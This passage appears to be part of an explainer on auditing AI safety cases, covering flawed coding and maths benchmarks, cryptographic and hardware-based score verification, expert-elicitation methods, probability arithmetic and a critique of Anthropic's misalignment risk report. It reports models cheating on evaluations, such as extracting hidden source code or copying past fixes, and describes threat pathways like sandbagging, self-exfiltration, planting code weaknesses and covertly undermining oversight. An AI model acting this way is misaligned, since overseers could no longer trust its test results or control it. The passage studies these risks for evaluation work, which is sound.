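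OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. A researcher, assisted by AI agents that investigated the tasks, judged 200 to be broken, while engineers in a separate review judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

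By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. One reason models could pass broken tasks is that some of the hidden tests checked so little that an incomplete fix was enough. Another is copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

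An outsider had found many of the faults earlier. The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the whole set in which 15–24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. Its author reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. A reviewer can audit a public benchmark without a developer's cooperation, so regulators could have the benchmark audited once for all the safety cases that cite it.

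Problems written by experts can also contain errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a month later, after human review, 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed, for a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%).

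A sound test can also give very different results depending on how its owner scores it. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in this way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for scoring attempts that involved cheating.

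| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three figures come from the same runs, so recalculation would confirm each of them. A reader could not detect the problem from the confidence intervals either, since the one for 11.3 hours ends at 40, far below 270. An interval accounts for the chance involved in which tasks the model happened to pass, but not for uncertainty about what should count as passing.

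METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the safety case claims. Counting a stolen answer as a failure is reasonable if the claim is that a model can't do long programming projects, but extracting hidden code is evidence against a claim that it can't break into computer systems. A reviewer should ask how the developer scored cheating and what the result would be under the other rules.

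### Proving a score without a rerun

A reviewer may still wonder whether the stated model produced the stated answers. If the developer grants access, the reviewer can settle this for a few attempts by sampling and rerunning them. Two technical methods could settle it for a whole test while keeping the model secret.

Schnabl and colleagues use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The developer sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in encrypted test questions and scoring code. The processor runs the test and signs a statement linking digital fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions to the score, which goes into a public log. The auditor never sees the model, and the developer can't train on the questions because it never sees them.

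The prototype ran a compressed version of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Most of the delay came from running on a CPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in security features could reduce the slowdown to about fivefold. Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have broken into secure hardware environments of this kind before.

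Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a hardware maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights (the numbers that define it), which would no longer match if anyone changed them. It then runs the test and generates a proof that the committed weights produce the model's answers to the test questions. Checking the proof takes far less work than generating it, and the checker doesn't need the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed using such proofs to certify the scores of private models.

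Proving times have fallen very quickly. *DiFR* (2025), in its review of earlier work, cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds. At that rate, proofs for 300 test attempts of the same length would cost about $19 and take less than eight hours to generate, though proofs for the largest commercial models would cost more.

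Solberg's proofs are best suited to models whose weights are already public, because enough proofs would reveal secret weights. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg compares with his own, hides the weights, but by default each of its proofs covers only one token of an answer. Song (2026) says in *FlashProve-Next* that its proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a commercial-style server needs to process the same input.

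Both systems prove results for a slightly different model from the one developers normally run. Exact proofs need whole-number arithmetic, while AI models use rounded decimals whose last digits can vary with the hardware. The whole-number version in *Sable* chooses the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. *Sable*'s whole-number versions of two other models scored within two points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. These scores suggest that average performance is similar, but a safety case often depends on rare failures, which may differ between the versions. The developer would have to deploy the whole-number version or show that the two versions fail equally rarely.

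Other methods need less computation because they check less. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof. However, it reveals and checks only the values along selected paths through the network. Song, an independent researcher, proposes proving random samples of the computation that a provider ran. With his default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass.

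A proof that a model failed a test is valid even if the test is wrong, so neither secure hardware nor a complete proof would have caught the faults in SWE-bench or FrontierMath. If GPT-5.6 Sol passes a task by extracting the answer, a proof of its output will also be valid. Unless a developer has to log every run, it could run twenty tests and publish only the proof for the best one. The two inputs that the invented company took from experts were not computed, so a proof cannot cover them.

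## How are assumptions and expert estimates tested?

The invented company's expert estimates rest on assumptions, and so does its use of test results as evidence about real attacks. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require AI developers to publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications.

They single out three assumptions about tests of existing models. The first is that the developer has considered every way the model could cause serious harm. The second is that the proxy tasks are valid. These are safe exercises that testers use in place of dangerous ones, such as a hacking puzzle instead of an attack on a power grid. A low score is reassuring only if any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy. The third is that the testers drew out everything the model can do,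 which researchers call adequate capability elicitation. A model may score badly because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it underperformed on purpose.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify all three assumptions where the danger is misuse by people. For example, the developer could give its testers a version of the model without safety training and let them train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. If the testers still can't make the model do the dangerous task, ordinary users probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions for models that act on their own, since such a model might find routes to harm that no human has thought of.

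They list seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models. One is that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous capability for testers to notice them.

Under their proposal, a regulator could halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They believe that developers can't currently justify several of the assumptions, so a regulator who applied the proposal strictly would have to stop much of the work on the most capable models. A regulator could also require the list without the automatic halt, which would still help reviewers.

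### Finding the assumptions that nobody declared

A developer can only declare the assumptions it has noticed. To find others, a reviewer can ask, for each step of the argument, how that step's conclusion could be false even if the evidence is accurate.

| Step in the company's case | How it could fail although the evidence is accurate |
|---|---|
| Experts know of about 200 serious attempts a year, so the model will face 200 | A more capable model attracts new attackers, or someone steals the model and runs a copy without the filter |
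| The monitor missed 5 of 100 test attempts, so it will miss 5% of the attempts that reach it | The testers used plain requests that the filter would have stopped, and never tried the disguised ones that get past it |
| About 1% of comparable attempts have succeeded, so 1% of missed attempts will | The earlier attackers used a weaker model, or used no other tools alongside it |

Each answer in the right-hand column contradicts one of the company's assumptions, such as the assumption that nobody will steal the model.

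A reviewer could fill many pages this way, but most of the entries would not matter. To decide which to pursue, the reviewer needs to know how wrong each input would have to be to change the conclusion.

### Sensitivity analysis and break-even values

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to a calculation and seeing how much the result changes. In the company's calculation, doubling any of the four inputs doubles the result, so they all matter equally by that measure, but some could be further off than others.

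The break-even value of an input is the value at which the conclusion fails. The company claims 0.001 severe incidents a year and the limit is 0.01, so any single input can be ten times worse before the result reaches the limit.

| Input | Company's value | Break-even value | Evidence against the break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 200 | 2,000 | Experts' judgement |
| Share that passes the filter | 1% | 10% | 0 of 300 test attempts passed |
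| Share the monitor misses | 5% | 50% | The monitor missed 5 of 100 |
| Share of missed attempts that succeed | 1% | 10% | Experts' judgement |

If the test attempts were varied and realistic, the tests rule out the break-even values for the filter and the monitor. For example, a monitor that missed half of all attempts would almost never miss as few as 5 in 100. The conclusion depends most on the two expert estimates, because no measurement rules out their break-even values.

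Several inputs can also be wrong at once. If both expert estimates are too low, the combined error reaches a factor of ten when each is off by a factor of only about 3.2 (the square root of ten), with about 630 attempts and a 3.2% success rate. If all four inputs are wrong in the same direction, a factor of about 1.8 each is enough.

Break-even values also change when a reviewer corrects another input. If the monitor's miss rate is set to its upper confidence bound of 10%, the break-even number of attempts falls from 2,000 to 1,000, which is the top of the range the reviewer's new experts gave.

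The auditor only needs to check whether 2,000 (or 1,000) attempts can be ruled out, which is often much easier than predicting how many there will be. Suppose the filter blocked 500,000 requests last year, most of them harmless. The auditor has specialists read a random sample of 3,000, and they find one serious attempt. The 95% upper confidence bound is then about 0.16% of the blocked requests, or roughly 790 serious attempts. The auditor can therefore rule out both break-even values for that year, even without knowing whether the true number was 100 or 700. The company would still have to explain why it expects next year's model not to attract many more attackers, and why it believes that few attempts got past the filter, since those wouldn't appear in the filter's log.

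The auditor can ask the experts an easier question about the success rate, such as whether it is below 10%. An expert who can't choose between 0.1% and 2% may still have good reasons to think it is, for instance because most attackers lack equipment that no chatbot can supply.

Changing one input at a time can miss an error that affects several inputs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, gives inadequate capability elicitation as an example. If testers have underestimated what a model can do, every estimate that relies on their tests will be too low. SaferAI expects that if analysts included the probability of this error in their models, it would outweigh any other input. Break-even values also don't cover threats that the developer left out of the table, because those threats have no value to vary.

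### Auditing a panel of experts

The auditor can also examine how the experts arrived at their numbers. Many formal panels use a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers, and then answer again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core features as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

SaferAI tried a version of this on cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with a language model's help. They told the experts that the probability without a model was 25%. For each of five increasingly difficult hacking tasks, the experts estimated the probability if that task were the hardest the model could solve. Their estimates were 30–35%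 for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

The pilot's report is unusually open, so it shows what an auditor should ask for. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question. One of the paper's five authors was also on the panel. After the workshop, the organisers excluded responses from two experts who had misread the question. Excluding answers can be legitimate, but an auditor should find out whether the organisers would have excluded the same people if their answers had been more convenient. When the experts are the developer's own staff, as in Anthropic's survey about automated research, the auditor also has to consider what they stand to gain from the answer.

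Small panels are hard to avoid. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that these procedures are expensive and that few people understand both AI development and the relevant danger. In large panels, some people drop out. Of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 214 completed all three rounds. An auditor could compare the first-round answers of those who left with the answers of those who stayed.

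#### Wording and answer options

Experts who appear to disagree may be answering different questions. In the malware pilot, the experts wanted to know how well defended the target was, how long the criminals had, and whether a model that "can solve" a task does so once or consistently. SaferAI's later method defines "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a similar split over how much of all catastrophic risk comes from AI. Some experts gave a high share because they thought AI was involved in nearly every route to catastrophe, while others counted the non-AI routes as separate risks.

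The order of the questions can also affect the estimates. Some participants in the malware pilot felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The organisers also supplied a figure of 25% at the start, which may have kept the answers close to that number.

The answer options also need checking. In the study of 272 experts, participants spread probability over levels of harm. During a trial run, the organisers found that their $10 billion lower bound for a "catastrophic" financial loss was too low, because some estimates already put current damage above it. They raised it to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so no level covered a loss of $50 billion.

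Experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) explains that "catastrophic" meant either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, so a safety case that quoted the 10% as a probability of mass death would be misusing it.

#### Spread and discussion

A single average can hide wide disagreement among experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about that risk with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A developer could truthfully report either average, although the mean is more than three times the median. An auditor should ask for all the individual answers and check whether the conclusion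 still holds if the most pessimistic experts are right.

Experts' estimates from before and after discussion are also useful. The malware pilot had two groups of experts. For the easiest task, the four members of one group first gave estimates from 27% to 35%. After five minutes of discussion, all four gave 28% or 29%. In the other group, one expert went from 75% to 30%. Such a large change may mean that the discussion cleared up a misunderstanding, which is one of its purposes, or that the expert gave way to the majority.

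The two groups moved towards different views. One thought a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought real malware development was too messy for puzzle-solving to help much, and gave lower estimates. If Murray and colleagues had run only one group, its members' agreement would have looked like much stronger evidence than it was.

#### Questions with known answers

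One way to test how well experts estimate is to include questions whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes a method that scores experts on their calibration, meaning how often the true values fall within the ranges they give compared with how often they should. The method also scores how informative (roughly, how narrow) the ranges are.

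The paper cites advice that more than ten such questions are probably necessary. Suppose an expert gives ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time but do so only 70% of the time. This expert would have about a 17% chance of getting all of five questions right. With 20 questions, the expert would have only about a 4% chance of getting at least 18 right, compared with 68% for an expert whose ranges do contain the truth 90% of the time.

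Suitable questions for testing experts' calibration are easier to find in some fields than in others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity panels can draw on decades of incident records, while panels on biological weapons have to reason about attacks that have never happened. An expert who is well calibrated about past disease outbreaks may not be about AI-assisted ones.

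Similarly, an auditor can plant errors in estimates to test the people who review them. SaferAI falsified three of twelve probabilities, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave all twelve to a cybersecurity expert to review. For instance, it raised the estimated chance that attackers get their code to run on a victim's machines from 50% to 85%. The expert thought this was too high and suggested about 60%. He also objected to the other two false values.

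SaferAI concluded that its review process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. Three errors and one reviewer are weak evidence for this, especially since SaferAI had warned him that some values might be false. By the formula for perfect scores, a reviewer who catches three out of three errors could still have a miss rate as high as 63%. The test takes little effort, though, and a regulator could repeat it with more reviewers and more errors.

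### A quantitative model of cyberattacks

SaferAI later built one of the most detailed quantitative AI risk models so far. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per success to get an expected yearly loss in dollars. The model has the same structure as the invented company's table and relies on similar assumptions about independence.

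Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part. They estimated the inputs for only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and even that required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For the other eight, a language model playing five expert roles supplied the estimates. To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for each input from that expert's ranges, and calculated the loss. This produced a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure.

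The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently having ignored that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. In the combined results, the mean increase in risk was higher than three quarters of the values, so a minority of very high values pulled it up. An auditor would want to know which experts those high values came from.

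In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected loss. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, they reduced it. One reason was that the simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. Another was an artefact of the ranges. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is

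(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the estimated range without AI is 10 to 200 attackers, with 20 most likely. The mean is about 48. If an estimator thinks AI makes no difference but gives a range of 10 to 30 with AI, again with 20 most likely, the mean is 20. The calculated risk falls by more than half, although the best guess hasn't changed. A reviewer can find errors like this by comparing the ranges with and without AI, without knowing anything about cybercrime.

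The researchers also found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on one factor alone would still leave the total uncertain. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and suggest that the results are more useful for comparing risks and showing experts exactly where they disagree.

Not everyone agrees that experts should be asked narrow questions. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of this work on the forum LessWrong, argued that asking experts directly about total yearly damage would be more accurate. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, he wrote, they must disagree with the organiser's model, and the procedure hides this. SaferAI's side replied that narrow questions at least ensure that everyone estimates the same thing, but conceded that its model doesn't capture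 how attackers and defenders react to each other. They hoped to use both approaches in future. An auditor could already do so by asking the invented company's experts how often they expect a severe incident. If they answered once in 20 years, but their inputs multiplied to once in 1,000 years, the table would probably be missing something.

### When the ranges are guesses too

A more basic objection is that nobody can put meaningful numbers on events that have never happened. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that probability is good for describing randomness but bad for describing ignorance, and that the uncertainty in AI risk comes mostly from ignorance. It cites a study of a sceptical group and a concerned group whose probabilities of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of 250. Giving a range doesn't obviously help, since an expert who replaces an estimate of 200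 attempts with a range of 50 to 1,000 has to guess two numbers instead of one.

Lohn's alternative separates the evidence for a claim from the evidence against it. Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. The evidence supports a star on one face in six. Since two faces are blank, at most four in six could have a star, and Lohn calls this upper limit the plausibility. The gap between one sixth and four sixths is ignorance. Someone forced to give a single probability might say one third, but that number wouldn't show how many faces they had seen.

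Testing a break-even value requires a judgement close to Lohn's plausibility. The auditor must decide whether the evidence rules out a success rate of 10%, but not which lower rate is most likely. This judgement is weaker than an estimate, and people with very different estimates may agree on it, but it gets harder as the margin shrinks. If informed people disagree about an input by a factor of 250, a tenfold margin is too small to show that the claim holds. The auditor should then treat the claim as unsupported, because the developer bears the burden of proof.

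The developer can then try to widen the margin with better measurements. Suppose it tests its filter on 3,000 varied, realistic attempts and the filter stops them all. The upper confidence bound on the filter's failure rate falls to 0.1%, and the estimate becomes 200 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The break-even success rate is now 100%, meaning that the result would only just reach the limit even if every attempt that got past both defences succeeded. The developer would therefore no longer need its experts' estimate of the success rate.

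## When may the numbers in a case be multiplied and added?

The invented company's result of 0.001 could be wrong even if all four of its inputs were accurate, because multiplying them is itself an inference step. Each factor in a product has to be the rate that holds once the earlier steps have happened. A sum over the ways harm could occur has to include all of them. A reviewer can check both conditions without collecting new data.

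### Products and conditional probability

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second *given* the first:

*P*(A and B) = *P*(A) × *P*(B given A)

The last factor is a conditional probability. Analysts often use *P*(B) instead, which is correct only if A does not change the probability of B.

The company needs the monitor's miss rate for attempts that have already passed the filter, but its 5% comes from a separate test of 100 attempts. If the filter stops 99% of attempts, about 99 of those 100 would never have reached the monitor in real use. Suppose the remaining one was disguised well enough to pass the filter, and the monitor missed it along with four undisguised attempts. The test would still show 5 misses in 100, even though the monitor missed the only attempt that would have reached it. Using a miss rate of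 100% instead of 5%, the calculation would be 200 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.02 severe incidents a year, twice the limit.

Testing the filter and the monitor separately doesn't show how often both fail on the same attempt. If 1% of attempts pass the filter and the monitor misses 5%, the share that gets past both could be anything from zero to 1%. Multiplying gives 0.05%, but the true share could be higher if both defences have the same weakness, or lower if the company built the monitor to catch what the filter lets through.

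The break-even miss rate is 50%, so the company only needs to show that the monitor catches at least half of what passes the filter. Five unrelated attempts that had passed the filter would be enough if the monitor caught them all, since the upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be 45%. But the filter stopped all 300 test attempts, so the company has none to use. It could instead test both defences together, which would require no assumption about how they are linked. With 200 attempts a year and a 1% success rate, the result stays within the limit if no more than 0.5% of attempts get past both. About 600 varied attempts would support that if none got through.

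The experts' estimate that 1% of attempts succeed has the same problem, because people whose attempts survive two defences are probably more skilled than average. If the monitor misses 20% of what reaches it and 2.5% of the missed attempts succeed, neither of which is an extreme figure, the result is exactly 0.01.

### Common-cause failure

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because they rely on duplicate equipment. Suppose a plant has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures were unrelated, both would fail once in 10,000 attempts. But the same technician may have serviced both badly, or a flood may reach both. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima disabled nearly all of the plant's emergency generators. Engineers call failures with a shared cause like this common-cause failures.

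The simplest way to model it, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each machine's failures has a cause that disables all the machines. If each fails with probability *Q*, the probability that two fail together is

β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)²

With *Q* at 1% and β at 5%, the probability that both generators fail is about 0.0006, six times what it would be if their failures were unrelated. Most of this comes from shared causes, so a third generator would hardly help. The probability that all three fail is still about 0.0005, whereas it would be one in a million if their failures were unrelated. Engineers estimate β from records of past failures at many plants, and they use more elaborate models when a shared cause may disable only some of the machines.

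A reviewer can adapt the idea to the invented company. Let β be the share of the filter's failures whose cause also defeats the monitor, and suppose the monitor misses its usual 5% of the rest. At a β of 10%, the monitor misses 14.5% of what reaches it, which gives about 0.003 severe incidents a year. The incident rate reaches the limit when β is about 47%. That would be a comfortable margin by the standards of generators.

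AI developers have no comparable failure records, though. A value taken from generators would probably be too low, because an attacker may be looking for a weakness that the two defences share, while generators fail without anyone looking for one. A reviewer can at least ask what the defences have in common, such as the underlying model, the training examples or the staff who wrote the tests. If the company built both from one model, it has little reason to expect a small β.

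### Sums and complete lists

Dependence matters less in a sum than in a product, because expected numbers of incidents can be added even when the incidents are dependent. If two entries overlap, the analyst counts some incidents twice and the total comes out too high, which is a safe error in a safety case. If the analyst omits an entry, the total comes out too low.

The company's table covers only misuse of the service it runs, so checking the table's four inputs would not reveal the risk from theft of the model. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the model and releases it without the filter or the monitor, and that 200 attempts follow, of which 1% succeed. That adds 0.01 × 200 × 0.01 = 0.02 severe incidents a year, twenty times the total in the table. Since the table already accounts for 0.001 of the permitted 0.01, the chance of theft would have to be below 0.45%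 a year for the claim to hold.

### The formula in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report both multiplies and adds. In its section on misalignment, the quantity of interest is the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic splits it three ways:

*R* = *R*(listed) + *R*(unlisted) + *R*(engineered)

The listed part is harm from unintended misalignment through one of eight pathways. A model could do safety research badly on purpose, or sabotage particular projects. It could plant hidden weaknesses in code, or tamper with training data, to help later models. It could copy itself out of the company or keep running unnoticed inside it. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. The unlisted part is harm from unintended misalignment by any other route, and the engineered part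 is harm from misalignment that a person or an AI system created deliberately.

Anthropic then divides the listed part by kind of misalignment and factors each kind into a probability *P* that it occurs, the expected harm *H* if it does, and the fraction *U* of that harm that goes unprevented:

*R*(listed) = *P*₁*H*₁*U*₁ + *P*₂*H*₂*U*₂ + *P*₃*H*₃*U*₃

Subscript 1 stands for known misalignment, 2 for unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive, and 3 for unknown severe misalignment that depends on context. Testers would expect to encounter the pervasive kind, but they could miss the context-dependent kind because it appears only under narrow conditions. Anthropic supports the values with numbered claims, most of which translate into a label for one of the factors.

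| Kind of misalignment | Probability *P* | Harm *H* | Fraction unprevented *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Known | High (staff have seen examples) | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| 2. Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No label | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| 3. Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low, for *P* and *H* together (Claim 4) | See *P* | Low (Claim 5) |

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the formula an accounting identity (true by definition) and doubts that it is a useful way to think about the risk. The formula does meet the condition for products, because Anthropic defines *H* and *U* as conditional on what comes before them. The reviewer still has to check that the evidence for each label respects that condition.

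Claim 6 is the hardest place to do so. Pervasive misalignment that remains unknown has, by definition, escaped Anthropic's tests. thezvi therefore rejects the claim that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm, since whatever defeated the tests may also defeat the safeguards. The invented company has the same problem with its monitor. Anthropic makes some allowance for this by calling prevention only "somewhat likely" here, compared with "likely" for the other two kinds of misalignment, but outsiders can't tell whether the allowance is large enough.

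The factor *U* also needs care because it is a fraction of harm, not of incidents. Suppose safeguards stop 99 incidents that would each do one unit of harm, but miss one that does 901 units. They have stopped 99% of the incidents but only about 10% of the harm.

### Multiplying and adding labels

As thezvi points out, "very low" and "low" have no strict definition. A reviewer can assign ranges to such labels to see what follows from them. The ranges here are invented: "very low" means 0.1–1%, "low" 1–10%, "somewhat low" 10–30% and "high" 50–100%. Harm is expressed as a percentage of the worst catastrophe under consideration. The harm from pervasive misalignment has no label, so it is set at 100%.

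| Part of the sum | Labels | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High × low × low | 0.005% | 1% |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low × 100% × somewhat low | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low × low | 0.01% | 1% |
| **All listed harm** | | **0.025%** | **2.3%** |
| Unlisted | Low | 1% | 10% |
| Engineered | Low | 1% | 10% |
| **Total** | | **about 2%** | **about 22%** |

The highest value for the listed harm is about 90 times the lowest, although each "low" covers only a factor of ten. Anthropic concludes that this part of the risk is very low. Under these ranges, it could be very low or well into "low", and we can't tell which from the labels alone.

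The total is a sum, so it can't be smaller than its largest part. If the engineered part is low, the whole can't be very low. thezvi makes the same point about Claim 8, in which Anthropic rates engineered misalignment. Anthropic's final rating of "low" is consistent with this. Yet The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as believing that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Anthropic could be consistent if "low" in Claim 8 means "low or less", or if it measures one part of the sum on a different scale from the whole. Readers could check this if Anthropic gave numerical ranges.

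Labels also make a chain of steps look stronger than it is. In part of Claim 5, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, that monitoring would probably cover many of them, that staff would then probably detect at least one, and that they would then probably prevent the harm. It concludes that prevention is likely. If "likely" means 80% at each of the four steps, the chain has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Each step would need a probability of about 84% for the chain to reach 50%. Anthropic may well believe that its steps are that likely, and harm can also fail to happen for reasons outside the chain, but four likely steps aren't enough to show that prevention is likely.

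### How Anthropic argues for the unlisted part

In the table of invented ranges, most of the total comes from the two parts that Anthropic describes in the least detail. Anthropic rates the engineered part as low because anyone trying to build in misalignment would struggle to avoid detection, and few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. thezvi replies that someone could tamper with a model for a limited purpose and accidentally cause much worse harm than they intended.

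Anthropic relies on Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", for the unlisted part. It essentially argues that its staff thought hard about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe, came up with the eight pathways, and have a good answer to each. thezvi considers the list useful but insufficient for this role and compares it to a test set, which shows how a model handles new questions only if the developer kept those questions out of training. Similarly, the eight pathways could show how Anthropic's safeguards would handle a pathway nobody had foreseen only if Anthropic had not designed the safeguards with those eight in mind.

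The list of pathways has varied across earlier reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used nine, including leaks. Anthropic's February 2026 report had eight, without leaks, followed by a section on "Other pathways". *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), which summarizes a talk by the 2025 report's lead author, describes the nine as "representative". Representative examples are sensible for deciding what to study, but an analyst can't add them up and call the result the total.

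The scope of the total has also changed. In February, Anthropic included harm that a model causes inadvertently, such as through innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August analysis covers misaligned behaviour and, according to thezvi, explicitly excludes honest mistakes. None of the three parts therefore includes that harm, and even a complete list of pathways would omit it. A reviewer can find this in a few minutes by comparing the two definitions.

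A reviewer can roughly test whether a list of pathways is complete by taking an old list and counting how many later incidents or near misses fall outside it. If ten unrelated incidents all fit, the upper confidence bound on the share of unlisted incidents is about 26%, so the total risk could be about a third higher than the risk from the listed pathways. This is weak evidence, because small incidents may not resemble catastrophes, but it is better than the list-makers' own confidence. In August, Anthropic attributed its higher overall rating to incidents in which models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. None of the eight pathways is about such break-ins, which is some reason to doubt that the list is complete.

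### Six labels that rest on one claim

Anthropic's Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to assess and control them. Much of the formula depends on Claim 1, even though the claim is not one of its factors.

Six of the seven labels in the table of factors are reassuring, and all six depend to some degree on Claim 1. The exception is the "high" probability of known misalignment. Anthropic calls the harm from known misalignment low partly because it has seen no sign of anything covert. It calls pervasive misalignment very unlikely partly because it would expect to have noticed such misalignment in earlier models and in its tests, and it argues similarly, with less confidence, about context-dependent misalignment. The three labels for unprevented harm assume that staff would detect enough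 to step in.

The dependence comes from arguing that a problem is unlikely because nobody has seen it. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% probability that a model has a serious hidden problem. If staff would notice such a problem nine times in ten and have seen nothing, the probability falls to about 1%. If the model could conceal the problem completely, the probability stays at 10%, because staff would see nothing whether or not the problem existed.

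The argument "we have not observed it" also needs a thorough search, even when no model is hiding anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three break-ins. The scan missed a further set of transcripts of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The wider search strengthens the argument, but only for misbehaviour that leaves a trace.

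If Claim 1 is false, all six labels fail together, so they shouldn't be multiplied as if each had separate support. A reviewer can instead calculate the risk twice, once with Claim 1 true and once with it false, and weight each result by the probability of that case. Suppose the listed risk is 0.2% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false, and "unlikely" means the claim has a 10% chance of being false. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.2%. That is about six times the risk when Claim 1 is true, and most of it comes from the chance that the claim is false.

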